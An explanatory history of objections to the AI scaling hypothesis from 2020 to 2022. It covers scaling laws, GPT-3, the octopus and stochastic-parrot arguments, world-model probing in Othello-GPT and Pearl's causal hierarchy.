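# Resistance to the Scaling Hypothesis, 2020–2022: The Objections, Their Evidence and What Became of Them

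## What the scaling hypothesis claimed and who disputed it

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that general abilities will follow from training known kinds of neural network with more parameters, data and computing power. The idea predates 2020, but it became hard to ignore that year. The AI company OpenAI published formulas describing how language models improve with size, and a few months later it announced GPT-3, a model about ten times larger than any earlier one of its type. Over the next two years, a growing minority of AI researchers came to accept the hypothesis. Linguists, cognitive scientists, many machine-learning academics and researchers in symbolic AI (AI that applies explicit rules to symbols, as in logic or algebra) rejected it for different reasons, and often had different claims in mind.

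### Training, loss and the power law

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them, and engineers train it mainly to predict text. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe the training as a loop. The parameters start at random values. The model takes in some text, such as "the cat jumped on the", and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A formula compares those probabilities with the actual next token, a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and the loop repeats. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is always the next token in the text. Engineers then test the model on text left out of training, so that memorising the training set does not help.

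The error in this loop is the loss, which measures how badly, on average, the model predicts the next piece of text. For each token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3, and a model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. Data means the number of tokens in training. Computing power, or compute, means the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. This is roughly six per parameter per token, so compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

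In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported what happened to the loss when they varied all of these. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. For models with ample data and enough training, the results fitted a simple curve:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076 and N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

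Here L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. N_c is a fitted constant with no deeper meaning. Such a formula is called a scaling law, and this one is a power law, so multiplying the size by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of 5%. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.19 for one with 3 billion, which means the typical probability assigned to the correct token rises from about 10% to about 11%. Multiplying the parameters by ten cuts the loss by 16%, and halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

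Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data (exponent 0.095) and compute (0.050), and found that it hardly mattered whether a network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. They advised spending most of any new compute on bigger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the size of GPT-3 to that advice. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put more emphasis back on data, so "scale" covers more than parameter count.

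Both sides could cite these numbers. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the returns diminish, and a 5% gain for a doubling looks poor to anyone paying for it. But the curve held across six orders of magnitude in model size with no sign of bending. It has to bend eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly, and the team's own equations contradict one another at around a trillion parameters (an estimate they thought could be wrong by a factor of ten either way). They left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks, and most of the later dispute was about that question.

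### GPT-3 and its divided readers

GPT-3 was OpenAI's first large test of that question. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, using about 3 × 10²³ operations. They also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. The loss stayed close to the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute.

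The novelty was in how Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3. At the time, engineers usually fine-tuned a model, training it further on thousands of labelled examples of a single task. Brown and colleagues instead used few-shot prompting: they put a handful of worked examples, typically 10 to 100, in the model's input, followed by a new case to complete, and did not change its parameters. On LAMBADA, a benchmark where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4% against a previous best of 68.0%. This result counted against critics who had seen an earlier doubling of model size bring only a small gain on the same benchmark and concluded that more hardware and data were "not the path forward". On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 beat fine-tuned systems that also had no documents to consult. On Natural Questions, a similar test, it scored 29.9%, while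 a fine-tuned model a sixteenth of its size scored 36.6%. When asked whether one sentence implied another, it did little better than chance.

Readers judged GPT-3's uneven results according to what they had hoped for. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of the predecessor GPT-2, wrote within days that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the hype "way too much" that July, in remarks that Mind Matters (2020) reprinted from *The Independent*. Others thought the result was important precisely because GPT-3 was just bigger: nobody had designed the network to pick up tasks from examples, and the larger versions did it better. Both readings were possible in 2020 because Brown and colleagues could not say whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from its prompt or recognising tasks it had already seen in training. They suspected that the answer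 varied from task to task.

### The argument that prediction is enough

The best-known case for the hypothesis came from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, who published a first version in the newsletter *May 2020 News* (2020) and expanded it into the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Branwen's strong form of the hypothesis holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger copies, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

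The argument depends on the loss, which Branwen measures in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. A model that has learned only the frequencies of letters and spaces reaches about 5, one that can spell reaches 3 or 4, and at around 2 the sentences start to make sense. Branwen puts people at about 0.7. The gap between a good model and a person must therefore come from things that people know and the model does not, such as who in a story is still alive, or what happens to ice cream in a freezer. Each of these comes up rarely, so learning it barely changes the average loss. Perfect use of "he" and "she" would lower it by less than 0.02 bits per character. A small late improvement in loss could therefore correspond to a large improvement in ability.

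A network might still reach a low loss by memorising. Branwen answers this objection with an example from arithmetic. A network finds a table of memorised sums more easily than a method of addition, and it relies on the table early in training. But no table covers all the sums on the internet, so with enough data and a big enough network, the method becomes the more efficient solution.

Branwen conceded that the first half of this had "never struck me as convincing". A model with a low enough loss would have to understand a great deal, but the argument does not show that any real network will reach that loss. There might not be enough text in the world, or the network might go on absorbing surface facts indefinitely. GPT-3's performance changed Branwen's mind. That seems the right way to treat the argument, which gives a reason to run the experiment but very little information about how well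 it will work.

### Three claims under one name

People who argued about "scaling" were often arguing about separate claims, which can be true or false independently.

One version of the scaling hypothesis, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak scaling hypothesis, is that loss falls predictably as models grow. This is easy to test, but they consider it uninteresting unless loss is related to ability.

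A much bolder claim is that abilities follow from more of the same training, so that a large enough GPT-3, still only predicting text, would come to reason and plan. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin discuss a close relative of this claim, which they call the strong hypothesis, that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They object that nobody can refute it while its supporters decline to say which abilities will appear and when. The labels are easy to confuse, because Branwen uses "weak scaling hypothesis" for a different view, attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must invent the right algorithm for each part of a mind before enlarging it.

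The last claim is about methods in general. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), made it in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a year before GPT-3. Looking back over 70 years of AI, he saw a repeated pattern in fields such as chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but then simpler methods that could use more computing power overtook those programs. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning. He did not single out text prediction, and his claim is compatible with new kinds of training.

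Sutton's later position shows that a person can accept the bitter lesson and still doubt language models. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton argued that language models are the wrong starting point because they imitate what people wrote and have no goal against which to learn from experience. Sutton expected systems that do learn from experience to overtake them, as another instance of the bitter lesson. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the GPT-3 paper, took a milder position in November 2025, predicting that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what models can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). The Decoder (2025) reported that Sutskever later added that progress would not stall but that "something important" would still be missing.

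Some supporters of the scaling hypothesis never claimed that more of the same would be enough. Dario Amodei, who guided the 2020 scaling-law work at OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic, told Patel, in *Dario Amodei* (2026), about a 2017 memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It listed a few things that matter, among them compute, the quantity and breadth of data, and an objective that keeps working at any scale. Predicting text and reinforcement learning were both such objectives. Even in the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues agreed with the sceptics on this point. They wrote that scaling pure prediction was "likely to hit limits" and suggested adding reinforcement learning, human feedback and images.

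Whether an objection held up depends on which claim it opposed. If a critic said in 2021 that text prediction alone would never produce careful reasoning, a later model that reasons well after extensive reinforcement learning does not refute them. But that model is strong evidence against a critic who said no neural network would reason carefully without hand-written rules. Since 2022, both sides have often judged objections without making this distinction.

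### The camps

Linguists and ethicists, of whom Emily Bender became the most prominent, argued that a system trained only on text learns the form of language without its meaning, and that the race to build larger models was already doing harm. Cognitive scientists noted that people learn from far less language than the models did, and suspected that many of the models' correct answers came from shortcuts. Symbolic-AI researchers and their allies, such as Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, held that reliable reasoning needs explicit rules and symbols, either in place of neural networks or combined with them. Other critics, who worked on deep learning themselves, accepted learning from data but expected planning and understanding cause and effect to require new architectures or training objectives.

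Most of these objections were to the more-of-the-same claim. Only the symbolic camp regularly opposed Sutton's claim as well, and hardly anyone disputed that loss would keep falling for a while.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, Branwen recalls that researchers first scoffed at GPT-3 as a colossal waste, that the paper won a best-paper award within about six months, and that by 2022 people were dismissing its results as obvious. Branwen nonetheless called scaling "still a minority paradigm" and said most deep-learning researchers were uninterested or hostile. This is a partisan's recollection, and surveys are better evidence of what researchers thought.

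### Why people planning for AI risk cared

The dispute had practical consequences for people worried about dangerous AI, partly because it affected how soon they expected very powerful systems. If scaling up existing methods was enough, the route to such systems was already public and open to anyone with the money. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical forum post, describes widespread worry among safety researchers about an arms race and shorter timelines. Even people who were unsure about the hypothesis had reason to plan for it. Amodei recalls putting its odds at about 50/50 in 2019.

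The other consequence was for what safety researchers should work on. They could start straight away by studying models like GPT-3 if dangerous systems were going to be developed from them, but much of that work might be wasted if those systems were going to be something else. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later joined Anthropic, wrote in July 2021 that "prosaic alignment", meaning work on making AI built with existing methods safe, "might be the only kind we get". *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* quotes this remark and argues against it. The post claims that transformers, the network design behind GPT-3, mostly interpolate between their training examples and would soon give way to a different architecture, so too much safety effort was going into them. It also gives a chance of perhaps 20% that the enthusiasm for transformers was delaying dangerous AI by drawing money away from more promising approaches.

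Branwen complained more harshly that experts' reassurances about AI risk were worthless because the same experts would have offered them whether or not the hypothesis was true. In the essay, Branwen challenges doubters to name the specific task and number that would change their minds. The demand was fair, though Branwen could not be equally specific about what a larger model would learn, writing "I don't know."

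## Thought experiments about meaning: the octopus and the stochastic parrot

The linguists' case against the scaling hypothesis was the most sweeping because it applied to models of any size. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. Their examples came from GPT-2, but they presented the paper in July 2020, weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and it intensified a long-running dispute. Quanta Magazine (2025), in an oral history of the field, calls the years from 2020 to 2022 the "understanding wars".

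### Form, intent and meaning

Bender and Koller begin with definitions, and much depends on them. Form is any observable realisation of language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with a piece of language, such as passing on a fact or getting someone to open a window. Intents concern things outside language, though these can be as abstract as a bank account. Meaning is the relation between the two:

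M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M is the set of all pairs (e, i) where a speaker can use expression e to evoke intent i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

An expression also has a conventional meaning, the part that stays constant across all its uses. A second relation, C, links expressions to their conventional meanings. A listener works out the conventional meaning first, then uses knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker to infer the intent. For example, when a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to infer that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat.

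In Bender and Koller's argument, both relations link forms to something outside language. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, so its training data contain only forms. They conclude that these data hold too little information for it to learn either relation, and that more data of the same kind would not help. They also predict that such a system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" because it cannot connect its words to the world.

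### The octopus on the cable

In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is hyper-intelligent and very good at finding statistical patterns, but it knows no English at first and cannot visit or observe the islands. It learns to predict B's replies very accurately and notices which words appear in similar contexts. One day O, feeling lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

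O manages small talk well, because its replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O knows "coconut" and "rope" only as words and could not pick out either object from a group. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said when A wrote about similar-sounding things. A may accept this, but only because A supplies all the meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller note that A would discover the deception at this point, unless the bear killed A first.

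Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2. One completion included the advice to "punch the bear, and then run faster to the store". They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", and in five attempts it gave seven, six, ten and five, but never eight. They concluded that simple arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 and said they would argue the same of "any pure LM".

Bender and Koller give two plainer examples alongside the octopus. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, with no record of what the programs do when they run, and then has to run one. In the other, a model trains on English text and many photographs, with no links between the two, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are ridiculous, but use them to show what is missing from the training data.

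### The premises that carry the argument

The proof depends mostly on its definition of meaning. If meaning is a relation between words and something other than words, a learner that sees only words has no access to one side of that relation. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), which warns researchers against exaggerating the failures of language systems, calls this proof straightforward and convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning, but not all.

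The definition also means that good performance on a language task cannot by itself refute the claim about meaning. Bender and Koller discuss systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They write that if those systems ever matched ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their thesis. Their answer, which is consistent with the definition, is that accurate translation would then turn out not to require understanding.

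The argument also rests on a more doubtful premise, that forms hold too little information about the world. People write for reasons and about real things, so the patterns in text depend partly on the world. Bender and Koller accept that whatever O learns is a reflection of the islanders' intents. They call it "hopeless" to reconstruct the intents from that reflection, but they give no measure of how much is lost. In support, they cite evidence that infants learning English can pick up the sounds of Mandarin from a person who plays with them, but not from Mandarin television or radio. This is good evidence about how infants learn, but it gives little indication of what a machine could learn from reading billions of words.

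The prediction of failure also assumes that the missing relation will lead to a visible mistake. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980 did not need this assumption. In it, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions perfectly by following rule books. Searle granted the perfect performance but denied that the person understood Chinese, so no test of performance could count against his conclusion. Bender and Koller made the riskier claim that O will eventually give itself away, so evidence about real models can bear on it.

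They also excluded from the argument systems that learn from labelled relations between sentences, pictures paired with text, or conversations labelled as successful or not. A model trained in any of these ways might learn some aspects of meaning.

### Traces of the world in text

The most careful early reply came from Julian Michael, a language researcher, in *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay from July 2020. Michael points out that "it is not in the data, so nobody can learn it" would rule out learning any hidden variable, and statisticians learn hidden variables all the time. A hidden Markov model, for example, is a sequence of unseen states that produce visible symbols. A learner can sometimes recover the states from the symbols alone, and then needs only a key saying which recovered state is which. (The learner has to assume the right kind of model at the start, which is a large head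 start.)

Michael applies this to colour. Suppose O has worked out from conversation where every colour word lies on several scales, such as light to dark and warm to cool, without knowing what "light" or "warm" refers to. O then comes ashore, and A shows it an example of each end of each scale. O can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. It seems odd to say that O learned the word entirely on land. Bender conceded in the conference chat that a "toe hold" in the world, combined with the structure of language, could in principle take a learner a long way. The dispute is then about how much grounding a learner with unlimited text needs.

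The Java case suggests that the answer may be very little. Public code contains unit tests, lines in which a programmer states what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use these only if a human had equipped it to recognise them. Michael objects that the tests are easy to recognise from their form. Once a test has named a function and an input, predicting the next token usually means working out the function's output. The text contains the information that Bender and Koller wanted to exclude, and ordinary next-token training rewards the model for using it.

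Later work on vision supports the same reply. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), researchers can map the internal word representations of language models onto those of models trained on images, closely enough to retrieve the right visual concept from text alone. The paper describes an octopus that tries many transformations until its representations line up with the islanders' words. The octopus still has to search for a key, but the mapping between models shows that text preserves much of the structure of what it describes.

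### Meaning among words, and the arithmetic test

Other critics rejected the definition. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished a word's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. For example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same planet but present it in different ways. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a language model's representations can carry something like sense, even if text alone gives no reference. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects to treating nebulous words such as "understanding" as though each had one settled meaning, and argues that a language model could in principle master language much as a person does. It also questions the octopus example, because a creature that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some idea of what communication is.

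Bender and Koller had anticipated the point about definitions, and they reply that a theory that puts meaning wholly inside language ignores what language is for. That seems right as a description of human conversation, but it doesn't settle which abilities a system could acquire without meaning in their sense, which was the question that mattered for scaling.

Bender and Koller had made one testable forecast on that question, and it failed almost at once. By the time Michael's essay appeared, Gwern Branwen had given several of their prompts to GPT-3, a pure language model. It got the arithmetic right and produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Michael did not think the bear advice refuted anything, since GPT-3 had probably seen similar wildlife advice in training and Branwen had to work on the prompt. The arithmetic is harder to explain away, because Bender and Koller had treated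 numbers as an external world that a pure language model could not reach.

Michael defends the octopus test as "illustrative, not diagnostic". Bender said much the same in the chat, that the purpose was to show what O's input lacks, even if O could go undetected. But the published paper also says that O's use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone who understands. A claim that some future test will expose the system is very hard to refute, and Michael warns both sides against excuses for ignoring any evidence they dislike. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) makes the related complaint that the octopus test inherits the severe drawbacks of the original Turing test.

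Models have since moved outside the argument's scope, because developers now train them on images as well as text, on people's ratings of their answers and on tasks where a program checks the result. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of general-purpose models, had already noted that Bender and Koller seemed to allow for such training. It agreed that the octopus lacks crucial information but denied that this shows anything about general-purpose models as a whole.

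### The stochastic parrots paper and its harms argument

Bender returned to the subject in March 2021 with three co-authors in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). They asked in the subtitle whether language models can be too big. The paper repeats the claim about meaning, but most of it concerns harms, and most of those harms do not depend on that claim.

The paper became famous before it was published because of a dispute at Google, where two of its authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, worked on AI ethics. Gebru left in December 2020 after a conflict over the paper. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. The published version lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", affiliated with "The Aether". Bender's page of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, includes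 several headlines from December 2020 about Gebru's exit, one of which says the paper "forced" Gebru out.

The first harm is energy use. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that training one translation network, including an automated search for the best design, caused 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Because that figure includes the search, it is a poor guide to an ordinary training run. A single training run of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, used about as much energy as a flight across America. They noted that running a popular model might eventually use more energy than training it. They objected partly on grounds of fairness, because people in the Maldives face rising seas while companies train ever larger models of English and none of comparable size for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

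Scaling laws strengthen this argument. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues reported for compute, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by only about 11%, so anyone who relies on scale must expect steeply rising bills. The argument applies even to very capable models, which can use just as much electricity. But whether the expense is worthwhile depends on the benefits, so a critic who expects little from larger models will set a lower limit on spending than someone who expects a lot. Gebru has not softened her position. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, introduces a November interview in which Gebru describes a devastating environmental toll from AI data centres and says they are not really necessary.

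The next complaint was about data that nobody had examined. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* traces how web text gets into a training set and who is left out at each stage. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's data by following links from the discussion site Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, it filtered a much larger web crawl to resemble that collection. The builders of another large dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, a rule that also removes text by and for gay and transgender people. The paper uses the term "documentation debt" for datasets too large for anyone to describe after the fact. It recommends collecting only as much data as the budget allows people to document.

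That remedy conflicted directly with scaling, since a developer who followed it could not have built GPT-3 the way OpenAI did. The underlying complaint was well supported. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so outsiders had to study a reconstruction of GPT-2's instead, and they found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in it. The link between who uses Reddit and what a model will write is less direct.

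Bender and colleagues supported their claims about encoded bias with measurements. BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and GPT-3 could produce toxic sentences from harmless prompts. The researchers also criticised the measuring tools, since one widely used toxicity scorer gives higher scores to sentences that merely mention a marginalised group. These findings were about existing models, so they did not depend on a forecast. But they could not show how much later training would change what a model writes, as distinct from what it absorbs from its data.

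The paper's argument about trust is that readers interpret text by picturing the writer's beliefs and purposes, even when there is no writer, so fluent machine text looks more reliable than it is. Its example of real harm is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a machine mistranslated his words. OpenAI's own work supported the general worry. As Michael reports, people asked to tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Better models make the problem harder to judge, because they are wrong less often and trust in them is more often justified, but their remaining errors are harder to spot.

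Bender and colleagues also thought that language models were diverting research. About 26% of the papers they sampled from the main language-processing conferences since 2018 cited BERT. They asked whether, if a huge model can "cheat its way through tests" of understanding, anyone has learned how to build understanding or the field has been "led down the garden path". This warning has held up worst of all those in the paper, because the leading systems of 2026 grew out of the large language models that Bender and colleagues urged researchers to look beyond.

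### Do text-trained networks model the world?

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. The paper calls this a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by probabilities). The authors argued that the text it produces has no basis in an intent to communicate, in a model of the reader's mind or in "any model of the world". They inferred this from the training data, which they said never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

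Researchers can test the part about a model of the world by looking inside a network. The cleanest case is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues built in 2023. Othello is a board game on an 8 × 8 grid in which each move flips the opponent's discs along one or more lines, so the legal moves depend on the whole position. The researchers trained a network of the GPT-2 type only on sequences of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the network still learned to produce legal moves reliably, which it could have done either by exploiting surface statistics or by keeping track of the board.

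To find out which, Li and colleagues trained probes, small separate programs that read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the state of the board. The team then changed the internal activity so that the probe would read a different board, for instance one with a single disc flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Memorising common sequences of moves would not by itself explain this response.

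*Agentic Large Language Models* raises the concern that the probes in the first version were complex enough to compute the board themselves from simpler information in the network. Nanda and colleagues largely answered this later in 2023. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black or white. With those labels, a much simpler linear probe, which only adds up weighted activity, was enough. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) puts its accuracy above 99% from the end of the fourth layer onwards, and reports that edits along the same directions also changed the network's moves. Follow-up work found linear representations of the board even in networks with a single layer.

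These experiments refute the general claim that a system trained only on sequences has no model of what the sequences describe. It is less certain how far they apply to language. In Othello, the moves completely determine the position, so all the information is in the form, whereas a conversation about a bear leaves out most of the scene. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) places Othello between very restricted arithmetic tasks and the open-ended domains of ordinary language.

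The evidence from larger settings is suggestive but thinner. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes similar results for chess, where editing an internal feature for a piece or square shifts the predicted moves. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites work showing that Meta's general language model Llama-2 represents geographical locations and calendar time along simple internal scales. It also cites evidence that a model's activity after reading a prompt already encodes general properties of the whole answer to come, which fits badly with "haphazardly stitching". But a network does not always use the representations that researchers can find in it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) notes an argument that models may be unable to draw on such representations in later predictions. Its title reports that a few worked examples in the prompt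 bring out that use, which is a partial remedy.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. *MetaOthello* (2026) says researchers still debate whether such networks learn causal representations or surface statistics, but have converged on a working definition of a world model as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. Othello-GPT has a world model in that sense, but it has no connection to any wooden board. Bender and Koller could say that an octopus with a perfect mental map of the islands still cannot recognise a coconut. These experiments leave their claim about reference standing but contradict the 2021 claim that the text rests on no model of the world, if that is taken as a statement about all text-trained networks.

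### What became of the parrot

The phrase became better known than the paper, which has more than 8,000 citations. In lecture slides, Bender (2025) lists the paper's concerns as environmental costs, financial costs that shut people out of research, poorly documented and biased datasets, the reproduction of oppression, and text that misleads people. The list has no separate entry for a lack of understanding. The public argument, however, was mostly about understanding. At a Computer History Museum event, Bender and the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck debated whether chatbots really understand (Computer History Museum, *Parrots vs. Sparks*, 2025). Language researchers surveyed in 2022 had split almost evenly on a similar question. By November 2026 the phrase worked as a joke at the sceptics' expense. Aaronson (2026) used it that way in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann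 Hypothesis* and had to add a note for readers who missed the irony.

Two of the paper's authors published updates in 2026, Mitchell's titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot" and Bender's "Stochastic parrots: frequently unasked questions". Mitchell's title rejects a slogan that the paper never contained, since the 2021 passage describes language models and does not mention AI as a whole. Salvaggio (2026), who recommends Mitchell's update, goes through the 2021 passage line by line and reads it even more narrowly, as describing only what the generated text is based on, not the whole system around it. On that reading, a chatbot that looks up a train timetable is more useful but means no more by its words. Even so, Salvaggio finds it hard to accept the passage's claim that the text is not based on any model of the reader, because companies now adjust their models extensively to suit an imagined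 reader.

In an encyclopedia-style article from January, Bender (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She writes that programs that fold proteins, play chess, translate and produce text are "all separate systems", each built for a purpose, and that the shared label creates the illusion of one flexible learner. This is fair for protein folding and chess programs, but it describes language models poorly, because GPT-3 alone could already translate, answer questions and do sums, depending on its prompt.

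Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, think it is a mistake to dismiss the models as parrots for rhetorical effect or to withdraw the criticism whenever the models improve. They would instead ask in what sense the models work and whom they harm. The argument about harms then still applies whatever the models can do, which is also the most defensible reading of the 2021 paper.

### What a thought experiment can establish about future systems

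Bender and Koller made their octopus hyper-intelligent and let it listen for as long as it liked, so nobody could answer them by promising a bigger model, as they could answer a list of GPT-2's mistakes. If the reasoning is sound, it holds at every scale. It is this general because it assumes the system learns only from text, so the conclusion no longer applies once developers add images, human ratings or the results of running code.

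A thought experiment is a good way to find out what follows from a definition, but a poor way to find out how much a real learner can extract from real data. Readers of the bear story have to imagine what a superhuman statistician could do with unlimited conversation. Nobody in 2020 had experience of such a learner, and most readers picture something like the chatbots they already know. The conclusion that the octopus fails therefore rests largely on the reader's sense of what is plausible. The arithmetic forecast shows that this sense was unreliable, even among experts predicting only a few weeks ahead.

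The octopus thought experiment was more useful as a guide to what to add to language models. Bender and Koller suggested that a system could learn more of meaning from photographs, interaction and signals of whether a conversation had succeeded, and developers have since used versions of all three. They also accepted that large language models might become important components of a full solution, but objected to the idea that such models were already close to being a full solution themselves.

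## Theoretical arguments that correlation cannot yield causal knowledge

Bender and Koller argued that text holds too little information for a learner to recover meaning. Researchers in causal inference, the study of how to work out cause and effect from data, made a similar argument, supported by a theorem. They argued that a system that only observes which things occur together cannot learn what would happen if someone intervened to change one of them, however many such observations it makes. If this applied to language models, no amount of scaling could teach them the consequences of an action, which any planner or adviser needs to know.

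### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he set out for machine-learning researchers in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Questions of association are about what we can infer about one thing from seeing another, such as inferring a disease from a symptom. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y given x. Questions of intervention are about the results of acting, such as whether taking an aspirin will relieve a headache. The notation is P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that somebody has set x from outside. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

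According to Pearl, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. In another article that year, Pearl (2018) presented seven tasks he considered out of reach for systems that learn only associations.

An action can have the opposite effect from the one a correlation suggests. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented medical example. Patients who take a certain drug are 43 percentage points more likely to survive than patients who do not. Yet if officials gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, against 40% if nobody took it. Recorded survival was higher among patients who took the drug because doctors were skilled at choosing those who would benefit.

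### Two coins with the same record

A small example shows why more correlational data cannot yield causal knowledge. Suppose X and Y are fair coins that agree 90% of the time. Over many tosses, both will land heads about 45% of the time, both will land tails about 45% of the time, and each kind of mismatch will occur about 5% of the time.

Coin X might land first, and a mechanism might then copy the result to coin Y, making an error one time in ten. Y might instead land first and the mechanism copy its result to X, or a hidden device might drive both. All three arrangements can produce exactly the same record, but they differ in what happens to Y when someone places X heads up by hand.

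| How the coins work | Chance that Y = 1 after seeing X = 1 | Chance that Y = 1 after setting X to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A hidden device causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A neural network that predicts Y from X has the same best possible loss in all three cases, −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.325. A bigger network or a longer record brings the loss closer to that minimum and gives a more precise estimate of the 0.9, but neither shows which row of the table is true. A short experiment would show whether X causes Y. If someone set X to 1 twenty times, Y should come up heads about 18 times if X causes Y, and about 10 times otherwise.

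### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues showed that the coin example is typical. They describe a system with a structural causal model, in which a function sets each variable's value from its direct causes and random background factors. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a fixed value. Anyone who had the full model could calculate the answers at all three levels, but people usually have only data, and many models fit the same data.

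The causal hierarchy theorem states that data from one level almost never settle all the questions at the next. "Almost never" means that if a model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability that its lower-level data fix everything above is zero. For the step from association to intervention, there are no exceptions.

Even a perfect experiment also cannot settle every counterfactual question. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a randomised trial in which half the patients survive in both the treated and untreated groups, and consider whether a treated patient who died would have lived without the treatment. Two models fit the trial results equally well but imply opposite answers. In one, the treatment does nothing, so this patient would have died anyway. In the other, the treatment reverses each patient's fate, saving half of them and killing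 the other half, so this patient would certainly have lived without it.

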